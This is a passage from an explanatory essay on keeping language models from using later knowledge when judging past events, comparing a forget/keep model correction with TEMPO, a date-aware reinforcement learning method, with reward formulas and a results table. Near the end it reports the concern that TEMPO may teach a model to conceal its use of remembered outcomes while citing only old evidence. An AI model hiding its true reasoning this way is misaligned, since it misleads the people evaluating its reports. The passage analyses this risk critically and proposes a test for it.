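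The method reduced general ability only slightly. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 77.9% to 77.6% with the formula and to 75.1% with blocking. Running two 4-billion-parameter models alongside one with 27 billion adds about 30% to the computation (8 / 27).

In another test, Merchant and Levy had Gemma choose airline shares. They used reports on two airlines from 2014 to 2016 as the material to forget and reports from 2022 to 2024 as the material to keep. The correction made Gemma rely less on the airlines' old reputations. A test for hindsight would instead have to remove the newer knowledge and keep the old.

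The large model's weights don't change, so it still contains everything it learned. The method makes certain words less likely, which suits a question whose answer is a company's name. Merchant and Levy did not test the method on ratings of decisions, where the influence of later knowledge is harder to isolate.

For the swine flu programme, a tester could train the forget model on later commentary and the keep model on documents up to spring 1976. The correction might then raise the rating of the decision to vaccinate, by an amount that depends on α. On a general test of forgetting, Merchant and Levy could choose the setting that came closest to matching a model retrained without the unwanted material. Nobody has such a model for 1976, so the tester could not tell when the correction had gone far enough.

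The small models also have to write in the same format as the large one. If the large model starts its answer with a company's name and a small model would start with a bullet point, the difference between the scores may be mostly noise.

### Training a model to respect a date

A fact that a model must not use for one cutoff date can be valid evidence for a later one. Zhang and Stadie (2026) therefore argue in *TEMPO* that leakage is a problem of how models use knowledge, not of what they store. The TEMPO method leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to choose evidence by date.

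Each training question comes with a cutoff date and a known answer. The model writes a group of answers to it, each with a dated list of factual claims, some reasoning and a prediction. A checker corrects implausible dates and counts the claims from after the cutoff. If any answer in the group contains such a claim, every answer in the group is rewarded only for avoiding leaks:

reward = e^(−0.5 × number of leaked claims)

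A clean answer gets 1, an answer with one leaked claim gets 0.61, and one with two gets 0.37. The accuracy of the prediction doesn't count. Once every answer in a group is clean, the reward becomes

reward = accuracy × factors for citing evidence, its variety and the depth of reasoning

The extra factors keep the model from avoiding leaks by giving hardly any evidence. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

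Accuracy therefore starts to count only as leaks become rare. If each answer has a 10% chance of leaking, a group of eight has a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of containing no leaks. On one task, the share of groups with no leaks rose from 0% at the start of training to 81.2% at the end.

Zhang and Stadie trained two open Qwen models to rank shares by their returns, estimate athletes' pay and predict court rulings. They compared TEMPO with an instruction to respect the date and with TimeSPEC, the claim-checking procedure. The table gives the proportion of claims that leaked later knowledge, followed by an accuracy score from 0 to 1. A random ranking of shares scores 0.5 on average.

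| Model and method | Shares | Salaries | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, date instruction | 5.4%, 0.584 | 8.1%, 0.607 | 2.2%, 0.757 |
| Qwen3-30B, TimeSPEC | 1.7%, 0.517 | 2.6%, 0.638 | 0.1%, 0.824 |
| Qwen3-30B, TEMPO | 2.5%, 0.625 | 3.7%, 0.658 | 0.7%, 0.804 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, date instruction | 12.7%, 0.690 | 11.9%, 0.558 | 2.1%, 0.675 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, TimeSPEC | 1.5%, 0.590 | 0.7%, 0.656 | 0.8%, 0.811 |
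| Qwen3.5-35B, TEMPO | 2.4%, 0.630 | 1.7%, 0.631 | 0.6%, 0.741 |

Leakage was 2–13% with the date instruction and 0.6–3.7% with TEMPO. TimeSPEC leaked less than TEMPO in five of the six comparisons, but it needs web searches and several rounds of writing for every question, while a model trained with TEMPO answers in one go. TEMPO improved accuracy over the date instruction by 6–13% in five comparisons. In the sixth, Qwen3.5-35B's score for shares fell by about 9%.

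These leakage rates count every claim equally. Zhang and colleagues' influence-weighted rates for Qwen3.5-35B with a date instruction were much higher for shares and salaries, so the few leaked claims that remain after training may have a disproportionate influence. As with TimeSPEC, the evaluation checks dates in much the same way as the method does, so it could miss the same leaks.

A more serious problem is that TEMPO may train a model to conceal its use of remembered outcomes. All the training questions concern events that the models' pretraining data could have covered. Once the listed claims contain no later information, a more accurate prediction earns a higher reward, regardless of how the model produced it. The model could improve its accuracy by reasoning better from old evidence, or by using a remembered outcome and listing only old evidence in support. Li and colleagues suspected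 that ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the second method.

Zhang and Stadie believe the improvement is real because the trained models did better on the main test than the untrained models did on a control set of questions from after February 2026, whose answers neither could have learned. On shares, for example, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.630 on the main test after TEMPO, a rank correlation of 0.26, while the untrained model scored 0.497 on the control set, which is about chance. But the two sets cover different periods. The shares in the main test come from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, so a model that remembered which industries suffered would have had a large advantage.

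Giving the control questions to the trained models as well could show whether TEMPO had taught them to reason better from old evidence or to conceal their memory. If they had learned to reason better, their scores should rise on those questions too, but if they had learned to conceal their memory, most of the improvement should disappear.

TEMPO has not been tested on ratings of decisions either, and only part of it would apply to them. A rating has no correct answer to reward, so a tester could use only the reward for avoiding leaked claims. That might train a model not to mention the paralysing illness when explaining its rating of the swine flu programme, but the reward would be the same whether or not the illness had lowered the rating.
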